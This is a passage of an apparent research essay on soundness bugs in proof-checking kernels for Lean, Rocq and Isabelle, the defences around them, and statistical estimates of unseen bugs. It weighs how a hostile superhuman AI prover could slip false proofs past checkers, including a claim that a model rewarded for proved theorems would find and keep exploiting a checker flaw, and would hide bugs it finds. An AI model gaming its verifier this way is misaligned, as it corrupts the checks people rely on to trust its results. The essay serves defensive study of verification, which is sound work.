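# Do the known bugs in proof-checking kernels predict what a superhuman prover could exploit?

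## What a proof-checking kernel does and what a bug in it would allow

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are among the best known. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. It is the most popular among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

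Until recently people wrote formal proofs by hand, and slowly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody is going to read them all. Whoever believes the theorem because of that proof relies on the program that checked it, and above all on its kernel, the part that decides whether to accept a proof. (An operating system's kernel is something else entirely.)

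A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People have found such bugs for decades, and AI systems found many more in 2026. If AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, people will be able to trust its proofs only as much as they trust the checker. So it matters whether the known bugs predict what a hostile prover of that strength could exploit.

### From source text to verdict

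Here is about the smallest theorem one can write in Lean, which LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* takes apart for programmers:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The name comes first, then the statement after the colon, and then the proof after the `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

Lean's parser turns the characters into a tree. The elaborator, a much larger program, then fills in what the writer left out. It works out that 1 and 2 are natural numbers, that the plus sign therefore means addition of natural numbers, and which number `rfl` refers to. The result is a fully explicit statement with a fully explicit proof, called the proof term. In longer proofs the writer usually calls on tactics, small programs that construct part of the proof. Lewis (2023), in *Data structures and processes of a proof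 assistant*, a lecture for students at Brown University, points out that once a tactic has run, Lean keeps only the term it built.

The elaborator passes the statement and the term to the kernel. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is a member of that type, so checking a proof means checking types. The kernel works out which statement the term proves and compares it with the statement the user wrote. Here the term proves that 1 + 1 = 1 + 1, and the user wrote 1 + 1 = 2. The kernel computes 1 + 1, gets 2, finds that the two statements match, and adds the theorem to its list of accepted declarations. If the user had claimed 1 + 1 = 3 with the same proof, the elaborator would normally have reported an error first. If the elaborator had missed the error, the kernel would have computed 2 on one side and 3 on the other, and rejected the proof.

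A bug hunter's main goal is to get the kernel to accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Lean defines False as an inductive type, which is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its members, and for False the list is empty. To prove that a conclusion follows from a member of an inductive type, one must cover each way of building that member. False has none to cover, so any conclusion follows from it. A kernel that accepts a proof of False will therefore also accept short proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation and 1 + 1 = 3. A small flaw in a rarely used part of the kernel is as serious as a large one if it allows a proof of False.

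### Why the kernel can be small, and what else has to work

The kernel does none of the hard work of finding a proof. It also does not test whether recursive functions terminate, because the elaborator has already rewritten them into a form that always does, according to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, lists what remains: working out the type of a term, computing with terms, deciding whether two terms are equal by computation, and checking that definitions of inductive types obey the rules. Optional shortcuts speed up arithmetic and work with text. The external checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, does all this in fewer than 5,000 lines. An expert can read that much code, and the code stays the same whether the proof is one line long or 13 million.

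Isabelle and HOL Light instead keep their kernels small with a design by Robin Milner, which Paulson (2026) defends in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proof terms. Lean does store them, which takes considerable memory but lets a second program recheck the same proof.

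The kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must function correctly for an accepted proof to be right. Lean's logic has to be consistent, the kernel has to implement that logic, the compiler has to translate the kernel faithfully into machine code, and the library for very large numbers has to multiply them correctly. The operating system and the hardware also have to work. An external checker replaces some of these parts. For example, nanoda depends on the Rust compiler and on a different library for large numbers. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares several checkers to circles in a Venn diagram, where the user needs only the overlap to be free of faults. Every checker for Lean shares Lean's logic, so there is always some overlap.

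### What a hostile prover may do

The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a precaution and implies nothing about any particular AI's intentions.

An honest user gives the kernel only what mathematics needs, and does so through the elaborator, which catches many malformed declarations first. An adversarial prover picks its input to get a false statement accepted. It can write a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside the proof assistant and can send declarations straight to the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls the idea of restricting metaprograms misguided, since an attacker could just as well write Lean's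 compiled files by hand. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations without help. The working assumption is that the prover may study the source code of every checker and submit any file of any length, but cannot choose the theorem, the set of checkers or the machine they run on.

The first reason to be careful with the historical record of bugs is that decades of ordinary use have tested kernels on the inputs mathematicians write, which are a tiny and fairly well-behaved part of the inputs a kernel can read.

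A false claim can get through in four ways. The first is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, but the opposite mistake can make a famous conjecture trivially true, so that a valid proof of it establishes nothing of interest. No kernel can detect such mistakes, and kernel bugs have no bearing on them.

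Another way is to tamper with elaboration. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that a single line can make Lean read the plus sign as multiplication. After that line, 1 + 0 = 0 is true, Lean prints the theorem in exactly that form, and the standard tools of the time did not flag it. The kernel had correctly checked a true statement about multiplication. Metaprograms can do much more, since they can run arbitrary code, including code that alters the Lean installation.

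In a kernel bug in the strict sense, the kernel accepts a term that does not prove the statement, even though the statement is the intended one and nobody has tampered with anything.

The last kind of fault lies beneath the kernel, in the runtime, the compiler or the hardware. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had received Lean's check marks. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to the low-level function that extracts part of a string, and stresses that the kernel's soundness was not the issue. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

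Careful users have a good defence against tampering, so only kernel bugs and faults beneath the kernel affect what a hostile prover could do to them.

### Comparator and the export file

That defence is Comparator, a tool that rechecks an untrusted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. The user writes a short challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the prover supplies a solution file. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, which keeps their code from touching the rest of the machine, and exports each result to a file. It then compares the two statements and every definition they depend on. It also confirms that the proof uses only the axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) that the user allows, normally Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it runs the exported proof through Lean's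 kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda.

Most of the protection comes from the export file, a plain list of declarations in the kernel's own language that contains no code anyone has to run. Rute's trick fails here because the export shows that the plus sign refers to multiplication in the solution and to addition in the challenge. Comparator doesn't load Lean's ordinary compiled files, because Lean copies those directly into memory and a carefully corrupted one could be used to attack the checker.

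Comparator cannot compensate for a kernel that accepts a bad declaration from a clean export file. Two soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed six days apart in July 2026 show the difference. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that worked only for a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder tricks were available anyway, and it did not affect Comparator. The bug described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) is the kind to count, because it still worked after the export and a prover could use it even against Comparator.

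By the end of 2026 careful users had added more layers of checking. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records the checks volunteers ran over the following day, all of which a false proof would have had to pass. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Two independent tools matched its theorem to the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did several outside checkers written in different programming languages and two verified kernels, whose checking algorithms come with machine-checked proofs of their own. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports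 that nanoda checked the whole export in less than half an hour.

### Four senses of "predict"

Whether known bugs predict what a superhuman prover could exploit can be divided into four questions, and the record of those bugs may be good evidence on some of them and poor evidence on others.

- Do more bugs exist? A long run of past finds suggests that they do, without giving any hint of where.
- In which parts of the kernel are they? If old bugs cluster in the code for inductive types, say, new ones may turn up there too, and developers know what to simplify.
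- How many are there? An estimate needs an assumption about how people searched, and bugs that users stumbled on may be a poor guide to what a deliberate search would find.
- Can a prover use them against the full set of defences? A bug in one kernel achieves nothing if another checker rejects the same file, so the prover needs a combination that works on all of them at once.

Known bugs may understate the danger, because most users never tried to break the kernel and recorded bugs are those somebody chose to report, which a hostile prover would not do. Deliberate search with AI has already found more, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three soundness issues found through adversarial testing. Training may also push models toward such bugs. One participant in Rute's discussion argued that a model rewarded for the number of theorems it proves will, with enough exploration,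 find a flaw in the checker and keep using it. Extra checkers do not reassure everyone either. Paulson, writing in July 2026, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager from September 2026, co-author Max bets $256 that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone discovers that it is flawed.

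Those on the opposing side accept that there are more bugs but deny that they would be of much use to a prover. They think the risk depends on the exploitable window, the period in which a prover holds bugs that together defeat every checker in use. Thomas, who takes the other side of the bet, expects further soundness bugs and expects AI to exploit them. But an attack on the kernel has to fit into an export file, which cannot run code and which experts can inspect at leisure, and he thinks such tricks are brittle enough that some test would expose them. Each new checker is another program the same file must get past, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Repairs can also be quick. De Moura's team had a fix for the more serious July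 bug an hour after it was reported. But if a prover keeps its bugs secret, fast patching does little until someone becomes suspicious. Until then, the argument depends on the checkers not sharing a flaw.

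## The bugs people found before AI joined the search

Rocq, formerly Coq, probably has the most detailed public record of soundness bugs of any proof assistant. Its developers keep a file of critical bugs found since version 8.0, released in 2004. A typical entry gives the component, the affected versions, who found the bug and a guess at how likely users were to run into it. The copy that shipped with version 8.20 in September 2024 has 56 entries: 49 fixed bugs, 6 unfixed bugs and 1 that probably nobody could have exploited.

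"Critical" covers slightly more than soundness bugs in the kernel. Some entries concern axioms in the standard library, the command that lists a proof's assumptions, or coqchk, a separate program that rechecks compiled proofs. The developers sort the fixed bugs under these headings:

| Component | What it does | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines | Decide whether two terms compute to the same result | 19 |
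| Universes | Rank types by level, so that no type can contain itself | 7 |
| Typing rules | Check ordinary terms, including recursive functions | 6 |
| Library axioms | Supply assumptions that must not contradict the logic | 6 |
| Module system | Packages definitions for reuse | 5 |
| Primitive projections | Give built-in access to the fields of a record | 3 |
| Other | Tactics' side effects, unsafe settings, reading compiled files | 3 |

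Rocq has three conversion machines. The basic one works through a term step by step. The other two, added in 2007 and 2016, compile the term first so that proofs with heavy calculations finish in a reasonable time. These two machines are involved in 18 of the 49 fixed bugs. The guard checker, which checks that recursive functions terminate, has no heading of its own, but the developers name it in five entries.

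The developers gave no risk estimate for 14 of the fixed bugs. They thought users were unlikely to hit another 14 by accident. Another 11 mattered only to users of a particular feature, such as floating-point numbers, and one mattered only to people who open a maliciously crafted compiled file. They thought 7 others posed a moderate risk or that users could hit them by mistake, and they rated the last 2 "critical" and "systematic".

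Almost all of these ratings are about accidents, but an adversarial prover doesn't depend on chance. The developers made this distinction for one unfixed memory bug, remarking that it would hardly do more than crash the program "outside a deliberate attack". Another unfixed bug can hide the fact that a proof's author switched off the universe check. VulnCheck published a security advisory about it in August 2026, *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, although coqchk rejects the resulting file.

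### Who found them, and how

Gaëtan Gilbert, Maxime Dénès, Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Guillaume Melquiond, who have all worked on Coq itself, found 37 of the 56 bugs, alone or with others. So people who knew the code found most of the bugs, and users who happened to notice something odd found a smaller share.

Few entries explain how the bug was found, but in those that do, a developer has often followed up a report that looked harmless. Dénès twice started from an ordinary bug report and found a critical bug. Pédrot was investigating why Coq refused to treat certain terms as equal, which is a safe error, and found that the same code could also make dangerous ones. The release note for Coq 8.19.1 links an inconsistency to an issue whose title describes a failed internal check, the kind of crash users report without suspecting anything worse.

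In 2014, Enrico Tassi found a bug by running Coq's checker, coqchk, on Mathematical Components, a large library. Coq had not been saving certain universe constraints to its compiled files. Paulson remarked that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the system's own kernel had missed. This appears to be such a case, though Paulson might reply that coqchk isn't independent, since the same developers maintain it and it shares much of the kernel's code.

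### How long the bugs lasted

The developers rarely recorded when a bug was discovered, so the closest available measure of its age at discovery is the time from its introduction to its repair. Only 8 entries give at least a month and year for both, and their median is just under four years. Using Coq's release dates to fill the gaps makes 41 of the 49 fixed bugs usable and gives a median of about three years. For the other eight fixed bugs, the record of when the bug was introduced is missing or contradictory, or the bug never reached a stable release.

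Ten bugs lasted a year or less, and eight lasted more than a decade. The oldest, a fault in how the module system compared inductive types, probably entered in version 7.4 in 2003 and lasted until March 2022.

A median of three years probably understates how long bugs of this kind stay hidden. It leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and a bug in a two-year-old feature can't have been hidden for more than two years.

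One change to the code illustrates this better than the median does. On 23 May 2006 Hugo Herbelin added template polymorphism, which lets a single definition, of lists for example, serve types at any universe level. Four entries go back to that change:

- In 2011 Bruno Barras's discovery led to a fix for a case in which two parameters shared a level.
- In 2014 Dénès fixed a mistake in the numbering of variables.
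- In August 2019 the developers repaired what they describe as a general form of the 2011 bug, after Gilbert found a way to trigger it.
- In November 2019 Gilbert fixed another variant, which the August repair had missed.

By 2011 every Coq developer could have known that this feature lost track of universe constraints. It still took eight years for someone to find the general problem, and the experts who then examined it left a gap. In this case a known bug was an excellent guide to where the next one would be, but it gave no indication of how many were left.

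The pace of discovery changed too. Researchers used to say that Coq had about one critical bug a year. The developers fixed fewer than that at first, with 6 of the listed bugs fixed between 2004 and 2013. From 2014 to 2024 they fixed 43, or about four a year. Coq had gained new features in the meantime, but several of the bugs found later had been there throughout the first decade, so anyone who judged the kernel in 2013 by its recent record would have been far too optimistic.

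### Three kinds of mistake

The guard checker exists because a function that never finishes can be used to prove anything. Suppose a function is declared to return a proof of False for every number, and it computes that proof by calling itself on the same number. The function is well typed. If the kernel accepted it, applying it to 0 would count as a proof of False, even though the computation would never finish. The guard checker therefore requires every recursive call to take a smaller piece of the original argument, such as the tail of a list. To enforce this, it tracks which variables stand for smaller pieces.

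Kernels identify variables by number. In the usual scheme, 0 means the variable introduced most recently, 1 the one before it, and so on. When the checker moves into a part of the term that introduces a new variable, the older variables' numbers go up by one, and the checker has to renumber its list to match. Coq's code left out this step in one place, so an entry in the list could refer to the wrong variable and the checker could approve a recursive call on something that was not smaller. The mistake probably dated from the mid-1990s. Barras found and fixed it in December 2008.

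A second guard-checker bug was in the specification, so comparing the code with the specification would not have revealed it. One of Coq's libraries assumed propositional extensionality, an axiom by which two statements that imply each other are equal. The guard checker assumed that a smaller piece stays smaller when a proof converts it from one type to another along an equality. The axiom makes it possible to create equalities for which that is wrong, and the checker then accepts a function that never finishes. The library had been inconsistent since it first appeared in version 6.1, in 1996, and the developers tightened the rule in October 2014. People have continued to find bugs in the guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order* describes one that was in every version before 9.2.0.

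The fast evaluators have more mundane bugs. In Rocq, the constructors of an inductive type are the ways to build a member of it, so a type for the days of the week has seven. The logic guarantees that different constructors give different members, so one can prove that Monday is not Tuesday. The bytecode machine labelled constructors with small numbers and had room for only 256 labels. In a type with more constructors than that, two of them got the same label, and the machine treated them as equal. Since one could also prove them different, the two results together gave a proof of False.

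The only thing missing was a check on the size of the type. The bug stayed in Coq from version 8.1 in 2007 until March 2015 because hardly anyone writes a type with 257 constructors, and those who do have no reason to use the bytecode machine to test whether two of the constructors are equal.

A similar collision affected the machine that compiles terms to native code through the programming language OCaml. It replaced characters that OCaml doesn't allow in names, such as Greek letters, with a code made of ordinary characters. But a user could also choose that code as a name, so two definitions with different names in Coq could get the same name in OCaml. The machine could then confuse True with False. The developers took only about four months after the release to notice this bug.

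### What happened when Lean tried to do better

According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), periodic news of unsoundness in Coq encouraged Lean's designers to make their kernel simpler. Lean's kernel needs no guard checker, because it accepts recursion only through a fixed rule that it generates for each inductive type. The early versions also had several external checkers. The design can be seen as a prediction that a simpler kernel would have fewer bugs. This held up for Lean 3, as nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its entire release history. Carneiro had also proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets is consistent.

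Then the developers rewrote nearly everything else for Lean 4 and added features to the kernel, mostly to make it faster. Those features introduced soundness bugs. The old external checkers stopped working, and Carneiro's consistency proof no longer applied directly.

One of the additions was arithmetic on large numbers, which caused a soundness bug in 2022. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 1,000 is the successor operation applied to zero a thousand times. That form is impractical for calculating with large numbers, so Lean 4's kernel stores them in binary and passes operations such as multiplication to ordinary fast code. Multiplication therefore has two versions, the definition in the logic and the fast routine, and the kernel is sound only if they always agree. If they disagree on even one pair of numbers, a prover can get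 a different answer from each and use the contradiction to prove False.

A single miscompiled expression, outside the kernel, was enough to prove False in Lean. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported an expression for which Lean's kernel computed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and Lean's compiled code computed 1. The optional tactic `native_decide` accepts the results of compiled code, so the two conflicting values could be combined to prove False. A developer had a fix in under five hours. Ordinary Lean proofs don't use that tactic, whereas Rocq's compiled evaluators are part of its kernel, which accounts for some of the difference between the two systems' bug records.

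Lean 4 also added support for nested inductive types to its kernel. An example is a tree in which every node holds a list of trees, so the tree type appears inside the parameters of the list type. Lean 3 translated such types into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel. The translation was slow and didn't cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, which means users must now trust code that they previously didn't have to.

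Carneiro concluded that good intentions are not enough, and wrote lean4lean, an external checker in Lean itself. It closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, and took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, compared with 45 for the official kernel. Rewriting a program line by line is a good way to find its mistakes. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found while formalizing lean4lean were also in the official kernel. He welcomed this because a proof that lean4lean is correct would then be strong evidence that the official kernel is too. But the similarity also made lean4lean, as he first published it, a poor safeguard against any bug he hadn't noticed while copying. The two programs used the same data structure for terms.

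The work also revealed that a lemma in Carneiro's own 2019 thesis was wrong, which invalidated the proof that a term in Lean has essentially only one type. He still believes the result is true. The consistency proof doesn't depend on it, but a proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form.

People were starting to use such tools for real projects. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on which algebraic laws imply which others, rechecked its results with lean4lean, and its participants believed they were the first to do so. They call soundness bugs in the kernel "rare but not entirely non-existent".

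### Isabelle and the HOL family

Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and their relatives use a logic with far fewer parts than Rocq's. It has no universe levels, guard checker or built-in inductive types. Programs outside the kernel construct inductive types from more basic definitions. PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI International, has no small kernel, and its users have to trust large automatic decision procedures. Based on design alone, one would expect the HOL family to have the fewest soundness bugs, Rocq to have more and PVS to have the most.

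The HOL family has had bugs too. A well-known one in Isabelle came from one of the few features it had added to the basic logic. A definition in HOL is normally safe because it only names something that already exists. Isabelle also lets users declare a constant first and define it later, which is useful when a symbol such as plus needs a different meaning for each type. Someone could abuse this to define a truth value as its own negation, so Isabelle checks for circular definitions and rejects them.

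In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a circular definition that Isabelle accepted. It first declares a truth value, c, without defining it. It then defines a type whose members are the values true and c, and finally defines c as the claim that this type has more than one member. If c is true, the type has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true.

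Isabelle had tracked which constants each definition used, but not dependencies that passed through types. The fix was to track both. As with propositional extensionality in Coq, each feature involved was harmless alone, and in years of ordinary use nobody had combined them in this way. Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges its past soundness bugs and says that for all he knows somebody will discover a monstrous new one tomorrow.

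### Rare features

Many of these bugs appeared only under unusual conditions, such as a type with hundreds of constructors, a Greek letter under a particular compiler, or a type definition in the middle of a half-finished constant. Carneiro says soundness bugs tend to be in places with too few tests because the developer never thought of the error.

Ordinary use provides limited evidence that a kernel is sound. A kernel can fail by rejecting a valid proof or by accepting an invalid one. Mathematicians notice at once when it rejects a valid proof, because their work stops. They rarely notice that it would accept an invalid one, because they mostly submit correct proofs of true statements, and a kernel with a soundness bug accepts those just as a sound one would. Their mistaken attempts usually fail in the elaborator and never reach the kernel. A million accepted proofs therefore show that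 the kernel can recognize valid proofs, but they are much weaker evidence that it would reject a clever invalid one.

In *What do you think of axioms?*, a forum thread from before the repair of August 2019, a Coq user named native compilation and primitive projections, both fairly new, as likely places for undiscovered soundness bugs. Between late 2021 and 2023, the developers fixed five bugs that affected native compilation. Two of these were already in the code when the user made the prediction. The other three came with floating-point numbers and arrays, which Coq added in 2020 and 2021. The user was right about native compilation, but nobody could have predicted those three bugs from the list as it stood in 2019. Built-in integers, floating-point numbers and arrays, which arrived in versions 8.10 to 8.13, account for 11 of the 49 fixed bugs.

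One good reply to the pessimistic reading is that heavy use keeps the commonly used code fairly clean. The bug rated "critical", which made multiplication of large numbers wrong on 32-bit computers, lasted only a few months. Another is that some soundness bugs, like the one Pédrot found, cause visible failures, so ordinary users help to find them by accident. The strength of the first reply depends largely on what counts as common use. The bug rated "systematic", which made the native machine compare the wrong parts of certain terms, lasted nearly seven years, from 2016 to 2022, but it only affected copies of Coq built with native compilation.

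People who knew the code found most of the bugs, many by studying it, so somebody had already searched the rare features to some extent. This is the best reason to think that Coq's list might represent what a more determined searcher would find. But these developers had other work to do and tended to look closely at whatever they were changing or whatever had just broken. The history of template polymorphism suggests that even a second and third look at the same few hundred lines was not exhaustive. Any estimate of the undiscovered bugs is limited by what we know about the effort that went into finding the known ones, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent looking.

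The most practical response is to make the checker reject rare features. The developers list Coqchk as unaffected by 23 of the 49 fixed bugs, mainly because it leaves out the fast evaluators. They list it as affected by 9, and for the other 17 the answer is unclear or missing. So leaving out a few features would have protected a careful user from about half of the known bugs, including nearly all of those in the largest category. Lean's kernel now similarly rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

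Refusing a doubtful feature helps less when everybody needs it. Universes and recursion have produced bugs for decades, and Rocq can't do mathematics without them. The template polymorphism bug of August 2019 was in every version of coqchk that the developers tested. Coqchk also had a weakness of its own. In 2023 Carneiro found that it didn't properly check the compiled files it read, so a crafted file might have run arbitrary code.

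All of this makes it hard to rank proof assistants by their bug counts. Coq's list has 56 entries and Lean 3's count is zero, but Coq is decades older, has more features, and had at least four experts who kept finding problems and a file in which to record them. An earlier version of Coq's list was marked preliminary and named bugs that were still waiting for an entry. Even the 2024 version mentions further bugs in beta releases "from memory", and several old ones that nobody had assessed. A project that kept no such file would appear to have a cleaner history. Lean 3 may well have had a better kernel, but far fewer people had tried to break it.

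## Estimating unseen bugs from the ones already found

Donaldson (2026), who has worked on formal proof and automated testing, writes that the number of bugs a test finds depends as much on how reliable the program already was as on how clever the test is. Researchers in reliability theory try to separate these two effects, mostly for programs that fail by accident.

### Bugs that ordinary proofs rarely reach

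Suppose a kernel has several soundness bugs, and a proof picked at random from those people submit triggers bug i with probability p_i. The probability that n such proofs all miss that bug is (1 − p_i)^n. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number that nobody has triggered yet:

expected unseen bugs = (1 − p_1)^n + (1 − p_2)^n + (1 − p_3)^n + …

In a hypothetical kernel with 25 bugs, p is 10^-4 (one proof in ten thousand) for 5 of them and 10^-9 (one in a billion) for the other 20. After ten million proofs, people will have triggered each of the 5 common bugs about a thousand times. Each rare bug has only a 1% chance of having been triggered, so on average people will have found 0.2 of the 20, leaving 19.8 unseen. Finding half of the rare bugs would take about 690 million proofs, 69 times as many. These figures assume that somebody notices whenever a proof triggers a bug,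 which is optimistic when the bug makes the kernel accept an invalid proof.

This kernel still has bugs, but the chance that an honest user's next proof triggers one is only about one in 50 million. The kernel's record shows five early bugs and then millions of uneventful proofs, so someone reading it might well decide that no bugs remain.

An adversarial prover isn't bound by these odds, because p_i only measures how often honest proofs happen to trigger bug i. For example, Coq's bytecode machine confused constructors in types that had more than 256 of them. A prover that had worked this out would have put such a type in its first submission and would certainly have triggered the bug. Such a prover is limited by how hard the bug is to discover, which has no fixed relation to p_i. A bug that ordinary proofs would not trigger in a thousand years may be obvious to someone who reads the function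 containing it. The prover also needs only one usable bug, so whether 2 or 20 are left matters little.

### What failure-free use can show

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) is the standard account of what testing can establish. Regulators wanted airliners to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flying hour, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how anyone could know that software was that reliable.

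On their analysis, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t0 hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t0 / (t0 + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Good prior reasons to trust the program would reduce the time needed, but most of the confidence would then come from those reasons rather than the test.

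The same formula applies to proofs. If a kernel has checked ten million proofs without a failure, there are even odds that it will check the next ten million without one, provided they come from the same sort of user. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of later use, and a hostile prover would use the kernel very differently from mathematicians.

They also explained why debugging slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. After 40 failures in the test data from one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.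 Most such models also assume that every repair works, but the August 2019 repair to template polymorphism in Coq missed a variant.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work was meant to show how each kind of evidence runs into limits that can shift, not to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers, for example, had since made much longer tests possible. They also distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults at all, and they call the probability that it has no faults the probability of perfection. This probability is more useful to estimate when the prover is hostile. A bug that one honest proof in a trillion would trigger is harmless to mathematicians, but an attacker can use it as well as any other. A kernel of a few thousand lines may be small enough to be perfect, but becoming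 confident of that through testing alone is slow.

### Bugs that turn up only once

The statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, that needs no assumptions about how many bugs there are. If n observations include s kinds of bug that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about s/n. Many one-off sightings therefore suggest that more new kinds will appear.

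*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. The chance of finding a new vulnerability is lower, since most new behaviour is harmless.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same ratio to estimate the risk that a user meets a bug testers haven't seen. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, and the true risk was 7.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound because it is too high on average, but with 25 reports it was below the true risk almost half the time.

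In the example of the 25 bugs, the expected number seen exactly once is about 0.2. Dividing by ten million proofs gives 2 × 10^-8, which is the correct risk that the next ordinary proof will trigger an unseen bug. But a kernel with 20,000 hidden bugs, each with a probability of 10^-12 per proof, would give the same figure. Good-Turing estimates how often users will run into unseen bugs, but not how many bugs an attacker could look for.

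The method also requires knowing how often people ran into each bug. Coq's file of critical bugs is a curated list with one entry per bug, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using. All 56 bugs would count as seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next bug is new would be 100%.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that a fuzzing estimate protects against attack only if the attacker's resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and the attacker's fuzzer is no more efficient. A superhuman prover would probably violate both conditions.

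### Searchers who find the same bug

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between searches. Suppose one team finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so its 15 bugs are probably about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap.

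The method works if the searches are independent, every bug is equally easy to find, nobody adds or removes bugs in the meantime, and whoever calculates the estimate can see both lists. Unequal difficulty alone can make the estimate far too low. If two teams each ran ten million ordinary proofs through the example kernel, both would usually find only the same 5 common bugs. The estimate would be 5 × 5 / 5 = 5 bugs in total, so none would seem to be left when there were 20.

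AI reviewers also tend to miss the same bugs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that introduced known vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three in four. If their mistakes were independent, three such agents together would miss fewer than 2 vulnerabilities in 100, but the top three missed about 10 in 100. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the best four and missed 23, far more than independence would predict.

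The same experiment compared two generations of one model. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only 4 that the older model had found. An estimate of the total based on their overlap would have implied that the newer model had found almost all of them, but a still stronger searcher could show that estimate to be too low. Littlewood and Strigini similarly expected separately written versions of a program to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them; in July 2026, a false disproof got past two proof checkers.

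AI search also depends partly on luck, which gives some support for treating it as random sampling. *HoF-Bench* (2026) asked ten models to rediscover 95 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that AI had originally found. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 of them. Repeating a search with the same model therefore helps, but using different models for the same number of passes helps slightly more.

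An adversary creates a different problem by not reporting the bugs it finds. Even honest researchers can't see the whole overlap, because developers also receive private reports, as *MobileCybench* (2026) points out. A hostile prover could also report a few bugs that others had already found, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate of how many bugs remain.

### Whether the supply of bugs runs out

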